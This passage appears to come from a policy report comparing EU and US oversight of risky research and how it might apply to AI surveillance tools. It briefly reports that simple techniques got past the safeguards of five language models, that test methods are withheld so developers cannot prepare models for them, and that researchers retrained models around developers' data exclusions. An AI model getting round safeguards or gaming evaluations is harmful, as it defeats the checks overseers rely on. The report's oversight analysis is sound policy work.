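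Readers of the report may also be unable to tell whether an agency followed the panel's advice. If the panel recommended against a project and the agency funded it anyway, the report would have to cover the recommendation but not the agency's decision. The panel was due to exist by October 2026, so its first annual report may not appear until late 2027.

ASPR plans to post information on its website about the reviews of HHS research. It has also announced that a federally funded research and development centre will administer the panel. Outside organisations, often non-profits, run these centres for the government under long-term contracts. This gives the reviewers some independence from the officials who award grants, though the centre still depends on government funding. Using a centre may also complicate requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers the records of federal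 agencies but only some of those that contractors hold.

The White House will receive a fuller account than the public. Funding agencies must send annual reports on the reviewed research to the president's science, national security and budget officials. The reports include suggested changes to the process and what universities have reported about risky research they conduct with private money. The government treats the universities' reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Residents might therefore never learn that a laboratory in their town had reported such work.

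The policy also affects scientists' own publications. A risk plan can require a team to alert journal publishers before submitting a manuscript and can limit information sharing in other ways. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took and any information controls attached to their funding. The government suggests that editors consider stricter review for these manuscripts but leaves the decision to them.

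These conditions are closer to the EU's middle category, because they can restrict unclassified results through the terms of a grant. NSDD-189 allows such restrictions only where a statute provides for them. The government cites a 2022 statute on pathogen research as part of the policy's legal basis but does not explain how far that statute permits limits on publication. A university that objects to such a limit could reasonably argue that the agency must either classify the work or leave it open.

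### What local committees would have to post

Universities' institutional biosafety committees, rather than national panels, examine most biology research and decide what precautions laboratories must take. These committees have become much more open since June 2025, when NIH began requiring them to post their meeting minutes and started publishing their membership lists, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

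The draft biosafety policy that NIH released in August 2026 would go further. The comparison below draws mainly on NIH's (2026) summary of the changes.

| Record | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | On the institution's website | The same, in a required format, for at least five years |
| List of members | Published by NIH | On the institution's website, kept up to date |
| Incident reports | Available through freedom-of-information requests | On the institution's website, including those too minor to send to NIH |
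| NIH's response to a serious incident | No general duty to post it | Posted with the incident report |

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would give a university 30 days to post an incident report once NIH or the committee had finished with it. Reports of laboratory mouse bites and suspected worker infections could therefore appear online. NIH would also publish a yearly summary to show trends. At least two members of each committee would have to come from outside the institution, and NIH encourages committees to open their meetings to the public where possible.

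In its draft template for the minutes, NIH (2026) asks for a summary of the project, the risks and precautions, the committee's reasons and the number of votes on each side. Committees don't have to attribute remarks to individuals, so members can speak fairly freely, but the public can still see who attended.

Committees could black out trade secrets, home addresses and details that would "directly compromise institutional or national security". They could not black out the names of members or lead investigators. They would also generally have to leave in the names of the agents under study if that information is widely available elsewhere, even for agents on the government's list of the most dangerous. NIH also wants each institution to write down its criteria for redaction. Readers could then compare a blacked-out passage with the rule meant to justify it, but only someone with the original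 could tell whether the rule applies.

Under one part of the draft, institutions could send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre, which would remove identifying details before analysing them. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone, provided the incident had not infected a worker or released anything into the environment. Laboratories have little reason to volunteer an embarrassing mistake if it will be published on their website. The public would not see the details of individual near misses, but might get a much better picture of how often they occur.

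The draft would make only some local review public. Biosafety committees check whether a laboratory can handle an agent safely. A separate committee, the institutional review entity, assesses whether a project might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and the July policy requires it to keep records but does not require it to post them. A resident might therefore be able to read a university's plan for containing a virus but not its analysis of whether anyone should alter the virus.

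The draft is also only a proposal. NIH would give institutions six months to prepare after publishing the final version.

### Classified biodefence research

Some biological research is secret from the start. Governments study how an enemy might use a disease as a weapon so that they can prepare vaccines, detectors and treatments. Publishing the results could show an attacker where the defences are weak.

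The main legal limit is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. Its members may not develop or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Defensive research is legal, but it can look much like weapons research from outside, since both may involve the same agents and equipment. Whether a project is legal depends largely on its purpose and scale, and the convention has no inspectors of its own to check either.

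In the United States, departments largely review their own biodefence projects for compliance with the treaty. The Defense Department has a compliance review group, and the Department of Homeland Security set up a similar one when it began biodefence work after 2001. Members can read classified plans, so they can ask about a project's purpose and scale in ways outsiders can't. But they work for the department whose projects they judge, and they don't routinely publish their reviews.

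The public has two regular sources of information on US biodefence work. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, and the United States publishes its own online. These cover the biodefence programme's aims, funding, main facilities and publication policy. The State Department also issues a yearly report on whether countries, including the United States, comply with arms-control treaties. Both sources give the government's conclusion that its work is defensive but omit the classified project files a reader would need to check that conclusion.

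In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects that the government had left out of its yearly declarations. Officials defended all three as legal, but the newspaper reported that government lawyers had disagreed about one of them. Internal review had therefore raised the right question, whether the work was legal, but nobody outside the government could assess the answer until somebody leaked it. Other governments also had reason to wonder what else the declarations had left out.

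The 2026 policy could add a second set of reviewers. Its funding ban does not exempt classified or military research, so a secret project that might produce one of the listed outcomes should go to the ITPRB, which could then draw on the government's existing "national security biological review processes". The policy does not specify how many members must hold security clearances, or what happens if an agency refuses to show members a file. A member without clearance could not review a classified project, and the panel's public report would have to omit details that might compromise national security.

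## How the two systems compare and what carries over to AI

The EU and the United States both control risky research mainly through conditions on public funding. In the table, the EU column covers the security and ethics appraisals together. The US column follows the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy, which agencies are still implementing.

| | EU security research | US biology research |
|---|---|---|
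| What triggers review | A topic that the Commission flags, a yes on the applicant's security or ethics form, or a problem that staff notice | The investigator's written statement that the work may have one of seven outcomes, or a problem that the agency notices |
| Who reviews | National security experts; separately, outside ethics experts | The institution's committee, the funding agency and one national panel, the ITPRB |
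| Independence from the funder | The Commission chairs the security group; the funder selects and pays the ethics experts | Funding agencies set up the panel, and its members must have no conflicts of interest; the agency decides |
| Timing | Before the grant, with optional checks later | Before the award, then at least once a year for projects that the panel reviewed |
| Harms considered | Disclosure of secrets, crime and terrorism, harm to participants, effects on rights | Damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment |
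| What the public can read | Public deliverables and project summaries; no routine account of either review | Most research results, and a yearly report on the panel's recommendations, with exceptions |
| Audit | Officials decide when to check | The panel may audit up to 25 percent of negative statements each year |
| Sanctions | Reducing or ending the grant | Loss of current funding, up to five years without new money, and possible lawsuits over false statements |

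The two systems differ less in independence than they appear to, because funders choose the reviewers in both. Biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the department that pays for the research, but that would require an act of Congress, as Reason reported in 2025. Three other differences between the systems matter more for AI.

### Whether to do the work at all

The US government can refuse to fund a biology experiment it considers too dangerous, such as reviving an extinct virus, however well the laboratory would guard the results. According to Huxiu, a team led by an NIH scientist completed research of this kind in 2012.

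The EU's security experts can also have a proposal refused, but only because its information is too sensitive or the applicants could not protect it. The ethics reviewers can reject a project as wrong in itself, but they very rarely do. EU research law bans some research outright, such as Horizon Europe projects that aim at human reproductive cloning, but it has no list of banned surveillance research.

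Keeping results confidential does little to prevent harm that comes from using a system. A lie detector whose test reports are confidential can still be used on just as many travellers, which is a good reason to have EU reviewers ask the American question. But the biology ban responds to a hazard that most AI prototypes lack, which is that a more contagious virus can escape from the laboratory that made it. A lie detector tested only on volunteers in a university harms very few people, and the test may show that it doesn't work, which border agencies ought to know before they buy one. A ban on funding emotion recognition would stop such tests too.

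For surveillance tools, the better time to ask is when a consortium wants to test its system on real travellers or suspects. Cyber research is an exception because a program that breaks into networks can do damage as soon as it gets out.

### Who does the harm

Biology reviewers worry about thieves, terrorists and accidents. Nobody expects a vaccine developer to infect people on purpose.

The American list of harms reflects this, as it does not include rights. The list is open-ended, so a reviewer could add them, but the policy's examples are harms to whole systems, such as trade losses in an important farm commodity or hospitals that cannot cope with a surge in admissions. Investigators must also consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, which the policy does not define.

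The person who does harm with security AI is often its customer, such as a border guard who relies on a lie detector. Undheim (2024), in *The whack-a-mole governance challenge for AI-enabled synthetic biology*, asks of the dual-use rules, "Whose security are we trying to protect?" Security at a border usually means the state's security.

That affects who should sit on a review panel. A police officer on a panel about viruses may know how criminals could obtain one and has no stake in the grant, but on a panel about police software the same officer represents the future buyer. A European copy of the American panel would need lawyers who handle asylum and criminal cases, and it could hear the police as witnesses without making them members.

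### General capabilities and easy copies

Biologists can usually name the change that worries them. A laboratory can test, for instance, whether a virus can infect a new species. AI capabilities are harder to sort. *Hephaestus* (2026), a proposal for an AI system that does cybersecurity research, acknowledges that the offensive and defensive uses of a capability are difficult to separate in the code. For example, a program that finds unpatched flaws in a hospital's network is useful both to the hospital and to anyone who wants to blackmail it.

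A small change can even reverse a system's purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how researchers changed a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours, it had produced tens of thousands of candidates.

Copying is an even bigger problem, because once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can monitor its users, filter its output or take it back. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of AI tools for biology in which 61.5 percent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source.

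A person with a dangerous biological design still needs DNA and usually orders it from a company, which creates a chance to intervene. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed an open letter in June 2026 asking lawmakers to require screening and records of such orders, according to Nextgov. Someone who steals a face-recognition model can use it without ordering any material, so there is no similar step at which to intervene.

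The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. The bird-flu papers of 2011 were only text, and officials could not work out how to share them safely either. And to pick one person out of a crowd, a police force needs more than a model. It also needs cameras across a city and a database of faces, which a thief cannot take away on a laptop. Reviewers could therefore set a threshold based on what a project would let its user do, such as identify people in public without their knowledge. That would be closer to the seven biological outcomes than a list of dangerous algorithms would be.

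### Proposals to review AI like risky biology

Grinbaum and Adomaitis, who want the rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC) extended to generative AI, took the seven categories of experiment from biology and reworded them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In shortened form:

| Biology research that | Language models that |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Make disinformation or cyberattacks more effective |
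| Weakens immunity or vaccines | Outpace defences such as watermarks and fact-checking |
| Creates resistance to treatment or helps an agent evade detection | Behave in ways that are hard to predict, detect or control |
| Helps an agent persist or spread | Disguise malicious code or text |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Make attacks cheap enough for more people to carry out |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Lead people to rely more on AI output |
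| Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Give rise to new kinds of harm |

Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend that evaluators run standard tests for deliberate abuse and that independent people attack the model to look for unintended harm, with the results of both released alongside the model. They also recommend checking the training data for bias and quality. But they do not propose a committee with the power to stop a project, and they accept that voluntary commitments might be enough.

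The categories don't set a usable threshold either. Almost any capable language model fits the right-hand column, so a reviewer cannot use the categories to decide which project to read first. This may matter less to Grinbaum and Adomaitis than to an official with many proposals to review, because they value the DURC label partly for its symbolic and political effect.

Undheim tested a broader idea, that most if not all AI development should fall under the DURC rules immediately, and concluded that it "has some support". That support is thin, since only a handful of the 204 sources in his review discussed how generative AI would affect synthetic biology, and he relies on Grinbaum and Adomaitis for the idea of widening the rules. He doesn't say who would review AI projects or what the cut-off would be, and he calls for the DURC rules themselves to be updated. He also observes that all research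 is dual use in some ways, which counts against the idea at least as much as for it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which deals with AI systems that plan and carry out research, is more specific about what to review. It proposes testing these systems for hazardous capabilities before release, basing access on who the user is and what they want to do, having institutions conduct dual-use reviews, and requiring a person to authorise each high-risk experiment. Much would depend on who defined "high-risk". The paper also warns that human review "may become perfunctory", as happens when one person has to approve hundreds of requests a day.

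*Hephaestus* would put part of the review inside the AI system, which would apply dual-use limits while planning its research, before anyone audited the finished work. Some subjects would remain thought experiments because live tests would be unsafe. Review during planning could stop a bad experiment sooner than a committee that meets once a month. However, it has the same weakness as the American attestation, because whatever is under review also does the first review. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) draws more loosely on biosecurity, pointing to access limits, publication norms and responsible research habits.

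Chan and colleagues propose that funders make support conditional on a biosecurity review at the design stage. Institutional and independent reviewers would consider a model's capabilities, its intended use and any safer alternatives before work began, and would review the project again as it progressed. The threshold would depend on context. Protein design, for example, counts as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one if the user can also order DNA or have a robot run the experiments.

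This idea would suit security AI well. A face-matching model would receive one grade on a researcher's computer and a different grade on a city's cameras, and its use on the cameras would need a new review even if the code had not changed.

### The pathogen-data proposal

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes controlling data rather than models. The proposal is based on evidence that biological AI models acquire dangerous abilities from particular kinds of data. Two models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for DNA, performed worse on virus tasks when their developers left viral data out of training. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

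The proposal has five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove who they are |
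| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than their known natural forms | Screening in advance |

The controls would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues call the examples preliminary and acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are designed to protect.

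They derive four principles from the history of research oversight:

1. The rules should be clear enough for different committees to reach the same answer. The old American test, whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", left too much to local opinion.
2. The enforcer should be a neutral arbiter, "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons".
3. Researchers should have a guaranteed date for a decision and a way to appeal.
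4. The rules should bind all scientists, including those who work with private money.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. Before collecting any data, the lead scientist would classify them, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification. The Board would examine the most worrying experiments itself. Its thresholds would be things people can look up or count, such as the family of virus, the traits under study and the quantity of data.

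Neither existing system meets the second principle. A European arbiter would have to be outside the Commission departments that pay for security research or want to use it. It would also need its own budget, because reviewers who depend on the funder for future work have a reason to agree with it.

The data controls carry over less well. They could work for viruses because finding out what a mutation does takes a laboratory, money and skill, whereas anyone can collect photographs of faces from the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude from the Evo 2 experiment that, even in biology, leaving data out of a model is not enough if other people can put them back. The researchers used data from 110 viruses to get round the developers' precaution. Police case files and recordings of intercepted calls are better candidates for control, because the authorities hold them and could demand a review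 before a consortium trained anything on them.

### A lie detector in the biology procedure

In a hypothetical case, a consortium proposes a border lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, and officials apply the American procedure to it, replacing "biological agent" with "AI system".

The lead scientist would have to state in writing whether the project could have one of the seven outcomes and do serious harm to society. None of the outcomes resembles a wrong verdict on a traveller, so the scientist could answer no in good faith. The review would then end unless the agency's staff disagreed or the panel happened to audit that answer.

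If the staff did send the proposal to the panel, the procedure would catch several problems. The consortium would have to set out the benefits as well as the risks, and the software would have no benefit unless tiny facial movements reveal lies. The panel might conclude that the evidence was too weak to justify funding. It would probably also notice that a smuggler with a copy of the software could practise until he passed.

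The reporting rules would help too. If tests unexpectedly showed that the detector flagged one ethnic group twice as often as others, and the definition of dangerous research covered that result, the scientist would have to stop work and report it within 24 hours. The panel might also publish its recommendations in its yearly report, although the exception for confidential business information could remove most of the explanation.

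But the panel would be looking for the wrong kind of harm. The detector could stop thousands of honest travellers. Some would lose an hour, some would miss a flight, and a few would lose the chance to claim asylum, but none of this would overwhelm hospitals or ruin harvests. The American threshold is "significant negative societal consequences", and a conscientious reviewer could decide that harm spread over thousands of people does not meet it. The panel would also have no say once the grant had ended and a border force had bought the detector.

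The EU's ethics form includes questions about profiling and discrimination, so European reviewers now start with better questions than American reviewers, though they have weaker powers. Combining the two systems would require adding rights to the American list of harms and changing the threshold so that reviewers considered how many people a system would affect and what each of them could lose.

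### Burden, vague thresholds and private money

Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the approach they recommend made little lasting difference to science when American guidance applied it to biology. The guidance asked biologists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also expect less established research teams to struggle most with strict rules, and they worry that developers would stop publishing models and data that others need to reproduce results.

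For AI as a whole, the burden of review may be a decisive objection. The objection is much weaker for publicly funded security research, because there is little of it. A panel that reviewed all 46 projects from the EU's 2024 civil security calls, including any without AI, would have read fewer than one a week. The funder has eight months to sign a grant, which also leaves time for a 90-day review if the review starts promptly.

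Vagueness is harder to deal with. The U.S. Government calls its 2026 policy a "single, clear standard", but the scientists Reardon interviewed doubted this. The problem is easier for security AI, because legislators have already listed high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act. A funder could require review of every project aimed at one of the police or border uses on that list, without first asking the applicant whether the project is dangerous.

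A list can miss dangerous work, as it could under the early American rules. Staff would need the power to add missing projects, which would make the rules somewhat vague again. Starting with a list is still better than starting with a definition that fits every language model.

The third objection is that rules tied to grants do not reach people without grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the main developers of generative AI rely little on government support. The U.S. Government has the same problem in biology, and has left it to a working group of agencies to explore the options. If Congress is slow to act on pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would let NIH begin with its own grant holders, as it did decades ago with rules to protect people in medical research.

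In security AI, the state has a second source of influence because it is usually also the customer. A police force can refuse to buy a tool that has not passed review, whoever paid to develop it. Unreviewed private work would still enter through the models inside these tools. A consortium may build its voice-matching software on a general model that a company trained years earlier, and the project's reviewers will not have seen that training. They can, however, require that the finished tool be tested on the kinds of speakers and phone lines that the police will encounter.

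## Ways to check restricted research without publishing it

If the test report on a police tool is restricted, the public has to rely on someone else to read it. Governments already arrange this for intelligence programmes, defence grants and police software.

| Arrangement | Who reads the restricted files | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection by a watchdog | The watchdog's staff | Which files exist, and whether the official reason for withholding them is sound |
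| Cleared review | Vetted experts | The published findings and, if the names are public, who reached them |
| A board outside the funder | The board's members and staff | Each decision, and whether the funder obeyed it |
| A public summary with a restricted annex | The funder and its reviewers | Whether the summary covers what it should, and whether later evidence contradicts it |
| Labels that expire | Everybody, eventually | The original documents, perhaps too late to act on them |

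### Watchdogs with a right to inspect

The European Ombudsman can read documents that an EU institution refuses to release. The statute that the European Parliament (2021) adopted in June allows the Ombudsman to open inquiries without a complaint and, according to EU Reporter, demand access to classified EU information. The Ombudsman cannot publish the withheld text or force an institution to do so.

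Inspection seems to work best against weak claims of commercial confidentiality. In July 2025, a journalist asked the European Commission for a university's expense records from MURAB, a €4.3 million Horizon 2020 project on medical diagnosis. The Commission refused to release any of the ten documents, citing the university's commercial interests, and did not answer the journalist's appeal. The European Ombudsman's staff inspected the files, and in May 2026 the Commission released most of the text, including passages it had called commercially sensitive.

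The inspection may not have caused the change, but nobody had to go to court. The process was slow, however. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, the Commission replied more than five months after the Ombudsman's deadline, with "nothing to justify that delay".

The Commission can also resist disclosure. In April 2022, one of its officials told a European Parliament committee that a contractor monitoring EU-funded projects in Libya had so far reported no violations of the "do no harm" principle directly related to the programme's spending. A journalist asked for the evidence and received little or nothing from 14 documents. In this case, mentioned earlier, an inspection found reports that the Commission had failed to identify.

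The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give wider public access* accepted some of the secrecy, because some documents could have identified the contractor and endangered its staff. But the Ombudsman also read a human rights manual that the Commission had withheld, and called it very generic. The Commission refused to release more, and the Ombudsman closed the case with a finding of maladministration. The public therefore knows that the Commission withheld too much, but still cannot check what the Commission's official told Parliament.

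The Ombudsman also suggested that the contractor could write a new, non-confidential document to support the official's statement. A funder could ask the same of a security AI project. If REA tells a parliamentary committee that a face-matching tool showed no serious bias, the people who ran the test could publish that conclusion with the figures that support it.

The Commission also rejected a recommendation to release more of four documents about its meetings with Thorn, an organisation that sells tools for detecting child sexual abuse material, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request concerning EU legislation*. In a similar case, the Ombudsman found the Commission's claims of commercial sensitivity unconvincing, according to *Commission hid information of environmental impact on mining projects, EU watchdog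 finds* (July 2026) by ClientEarth, the environmental law group that brought the complaint.

The Ombudsman's staff look for bad administration. They could establish that REA had no good reason to withhold a table of error rates, but they would need outside help to check whether the consortium had counted the errors correctly.

#### Auditors, data protection authorities and parliaments

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, has a treaty right to the documents it needs for an audit. It analysed 12 of the 18 projects in the pilot programme that preceded the European Defence Fund (European Court of Auditors, 2023). According to a summary by European Sources Online, the auditors concluded that the pilot had been of limited value as a test because most projects were still running when the much larger fund began. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from scattered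 project pages. However, the auditors were assessing whether the €90 million had achieved its purpose, as *Not ready for war* (Science|Business, 2023) explains, and not what the technology might do to people.

A report from an auditor doesn't prove that anyone examined the restricted files. The European Court of Auditors (2026), for example, describes its latest review of EU defence policy as "not an audit report" and bases it mainly on public information.

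Data protection authorities have stronger powers. In January 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor ordered Europol to delete data about people with no established link to crime. Legislators then changed Europol's rules so that it could keep much of that data, and the EU's General Court dismissed the Supervisor's challenge to the change as inadmissible. The order at least forced legislators to make the change in public. A data protection authority would be less useful against a lie detector that cannot detect lies but handles volunteers' data lawfully.

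Members of the European Parliament can read some classified documents under strict conditions, but they may not repeat what they learn. They can use it to ask the Commission better questions or withhold support for a budget, although they cannot fully explain their reasons to voters. The Libya case also suggests that a committee may receive an assurance instead of the evidence.

### Reviewers with security clearance

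Members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board hold security clearances that let them examine secret counterterrorism programmes. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the board studied the classified case files. It found no instance in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the country. The board published its report in January 2014, and Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

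Officials had defended the programme by citing secret successes, and only someone who could read the cases could test that defence. Readers of the report could not examine the cases, but they could follow the board's reasoning and compare it with the published dissents of two members who disagreed about the programme's legality. Although the review succeeded, the board began it only after a leak.

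A government can easily disable oversight by a board whose members hold security clearances. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it with one member and no quorum. Such a board is particularly vulnerable because nobody outside the government can review the classified material in its place.

The EU already uses cleared reviewers for defence research. Experts who evaluate proposals or conduct ethics reviews for the European Defence Fund must hold a security clearance from their home country, and the Commission withholds their names, which it would normally publish. The European Ombudsman's December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts of interest* describes how the Commission vets them.

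About 300 people had expressed interest in the work, and 52 of them declared an actual or potential conflict. The Commission relied largely on what candidates told it and didn't require a detailed declaration of family and financial interests, so it could have missed an ethics expert's shares in a bidder. The Ombudsman's staff also read nine internal notes on declared conflicts and found a systematic assessment in only two. But in all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the proposals concerned. It had the right to audit its experts but had not yet used it.

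Outsiders have little chance of finding such conflicts. The Commission hides the names, and it also withheld documents from a person who asked for the European Defence Fund's ethics screening in 2024. The requester appeals for the release of three of those documents in the published correspondence, *Ethics screening and assessments under the European Defence Fund*.

Reviewers can lose their independence even if they own no shares in the companies involved. They meet the same officials for years, depend on the government for their security clearance and may hope for another contract. Appointing them for one long, non-renewable term would remove one reason to please the funder. Publishing their names and interests would also help, although some experts might then refuse to serve. Most importantly, reviewers need the right to demand any file.

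Clearing a new expert takes at least six months, a delay that a standing group of cleared specialists would also avoid. If REA had ten such specialists, including some in bias testing and asylum law, it could send them a report within days.

### A board that the funder does not control

If cleared experts can only advise, an agency that wants to fund a project can overrule them. In July 2024, Senator Rand Paul introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 4667) in the U.S. Senate to prevent this in American biology research. The bill would have created an independent agency called the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The board's decision on whether a project could receive federal money would have been "binding upon the agency" that wanted to fund it.

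The bill gave the board access to classified research and let it order agencies to hand over records. Members could not have worked for the federal government in the previous three years. At most four of the nine could have current or past ties to certain bodies, including the Defense Department and the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Agency staff could help the board but could not try to influence its decision on research their agency funded.

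Paul and Senator Gary Peters introduced a revised version, S. 854, which is one of the two March 2025 bills mentioned earlier. The comparison below uses the text of the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025).

| | S. 4667, as introduced in 2024 | S. 854, as introduced in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed seats | Director, five scientists, two security experts; ninth seat unspecified | The same, with a biosafety expert in the ninth seat |
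| False statement by an applicant | Possible permanent ban from federal funding | Referral for exclusion from funding, if the applicant knew it was false |
| Urgent research | No special procedure | Agency may fund it temporarily if the board does not answer within 15 days |
| Yearly report | Public | Public, with a classified annex for Congress |
| Outside audit | None specified | Periodic audits by GAO |
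| Authorised budget | $30 million a year | $30 million a year |

Under both versions, outsiders could read the board's findings and decision on each high-risk project, along with any views that individual members chose to add. They could then check whether the agency had funded a project the board had rejected.

Neither bill has become law. A Senate committee approved a revised S. 4667 by 8 votes to 1 in September 2024, according to *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research Review Act*, a bulletin from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The American Institute of Physics's *Risky Research Review Act* page lists no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The same committee approved S. 854 by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to AAMC's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. That bill reached the full Senate's calendar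 on 17 September 2025, the last step listed in Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* tracker. It will also lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Meanwhile, the White House has created its own panel, the ITPRB, which can only make recommendations.

The biology board has no track record, but Congress has separated a reviewer from a sponsor before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974 and gave reactor regulation to a new commission. Separation does not guarantee independence, because a president would still appoint the biology board's members. The privacy board's experience shows how much the power to appoint members matters.

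A European board for security AI would also have to consider people's rights. Neither the 11 considerations that S. 854 lists for its board nor the harms in the White House policy include these rights.

#### What it would cost

Spending $30 million a year on reviews would be far too much for EU security research, since the entire civil security budget averages about €230 million a year. The EU would need much less because it has far fewer projects to review. If five experts spent four days on each project and were each paid €600 a day, a review would cost €12,000. Reviewing all 46 projects from the 2024 calls would cost €552,000, about 0.24 percent of the yearly budget.

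Secure rooms, permanent staff and clearances could multiply that figure several times and still leave it at a few percent. Delay may cost more, because a small company that waits four months for a decision has to pay its engineers in the meantime. The board would therefore need a deadline and should work alongside the existing ethics and security reviews.

### A public summary with a restricted annex

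The European Ombudsman's inquiry into the defence fund produced a good model for describing confidential files. Its *Report on the inspection of documents on how the European Commission ensures* that its experts have no conflicts of interest covers 15 confidential documents. It gives each document's type, explains the criteria officials used and reports what they decided, without naming any expert. Readers can learn that the Commission's approach was "not fully consistent" without seeing the originals.

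The European Research Executive Agency (REA) could publish a list for every project, with the title, date and label of each deliverable and the reason for the label. Outsiders would then at least know which documents to request. The titles of a few classified documents might have to stay secret, but the list could still show how many there are.

West Midlands Police in England and its elected commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019, with members from outside the force, and publish its papers and minutes. One tool it examined was a government-funded system meant to predict who would commit gun or knife violence within two years. In August 2020, *WIRED* used the committee's papers to report that the system had a coding error and that its accuracy was far below its developers' figure of up to 75 percent. The committee refused to support the system, and the police stopped developing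 it in that form.

To understand this, readers needed only the old figure, the new one and the committee's response, not the code or anyone's police record. But the committee only advises, and it can examine only the projects that the police bring to it, so a force that did not want its tools discussed could bring fewer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, publishes findings but withholds details of its methods, partly so that developers cannot prepare their models for the tests. In May 2024, it reported on five language models without naming them and found that simple techniques could get past the safeguards of all five. It has since published results for named models. The anonymous results showed legislators that the weakness was widespread, but they were much less useful to a hospital choosing between two products. The institute has also relied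 on companies to give it access to models before release, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

#### Trusting a summary without its source

People who write a summary decide what to leave out, so readers can fairly doubt it. The West Midlands case supports that doubt, because its summary figure of 75 percent was wrong.

A funder can make selective reporting harder by specifying, before the tests begin, what the summary must contain. If the grant agreement requires false alarm rates for men and women, several age groups and different skin tones, the consortium cannot later leave out an embarrassing result. A cleared reviewer who has read the annex could then sign the summary or publish an objection to it.

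The consortium could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the full report's file. Changing even one letter of the report would change the code. If REA released the report five years later, anyone could use the hash to confirm that it was the version the reviewers had read. The hash would not show that the report was honest.

Random audits would help show whether summaries match their confidential annexes. Suppose 10 of 46 summaries are misleading, and an independent team checks five of the 46, chosen at random, against their annexes. The team has about a 72 percent chance of picking at least one misleading summary. If only one of the 46 is misleading, the chance falls to 11 percent. Auditing a sample is therefore a good way to find out whether consortia in general can be trusted, but it would probably miss a particular one that misleads. Somebody should check the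 summary for every tool that will affect asylum claims or criminal trials.

None of these checks would satisfy a defendant who wants an expert to test the tool used against them. A summary can inform public debate about whether to buy a system, but a court may need the source code.

### Labels with an end date

The EU's label for sensitive deliverables has no automatic end date. American officials who classify a document must normally set a date for its release, and records of historical value are generally due for declassification after 25 years, with some exceptions. Even with these rules, a backlog of more than 400 million pages had built up by December 2009, when President Obama gave officials four years to deal with it. A 25-year limit would also be useless for AI, since a lie detector from 2026 will be obsolete by 2051.

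Computer security offers a better precedent. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, generally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. By the team's own count in 2019, makers had met the deadline for about 96 percent of flaws. The deadline works because it doesn't depend on whether the maker is ready. It suits flaws that somebody can repair, but it would be reckless for a weakness that has no remedy, such as a material that no scanner can detect.

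REA could make every sensitive label expire on a set date or after a specified event, such as the publication of a patent application or the repair of a flaw. REA would then release the document unless an official gave a written reason to extend the restriction. The public list of deliverables could show how many times REA had extended each restriction, so that anyone could spot repeated extensions.

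The weakness of this system is that renewing a label is easier than rereading the document. If each of the 46 projects had five sensitive deliverables, officials would eventually face 230 decisions for one year's grants, or roughly one every working day. They might well approve extensions in batches. Requiring a different official to approve a second extension would make this less likely.

### Dividing up a border lie-detector project

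The arrangements above can work together. Suppose a consortium is developing a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, and its grant agreement divides the results as follows:

| Contents | Who sees it and when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, partners, budget and places of any trial | Public at once | Travellers cannot object to a trial they have never heard of |
| Legal analysis, including how the law applies to this system | Public at once, without technical details | Knowing that a system may be illegal does not help anyone deceive it |
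| False alarm rates by group, with the number of people tested | Public at once | Honest travellers bear these errors, and a smuggler gains little from them |
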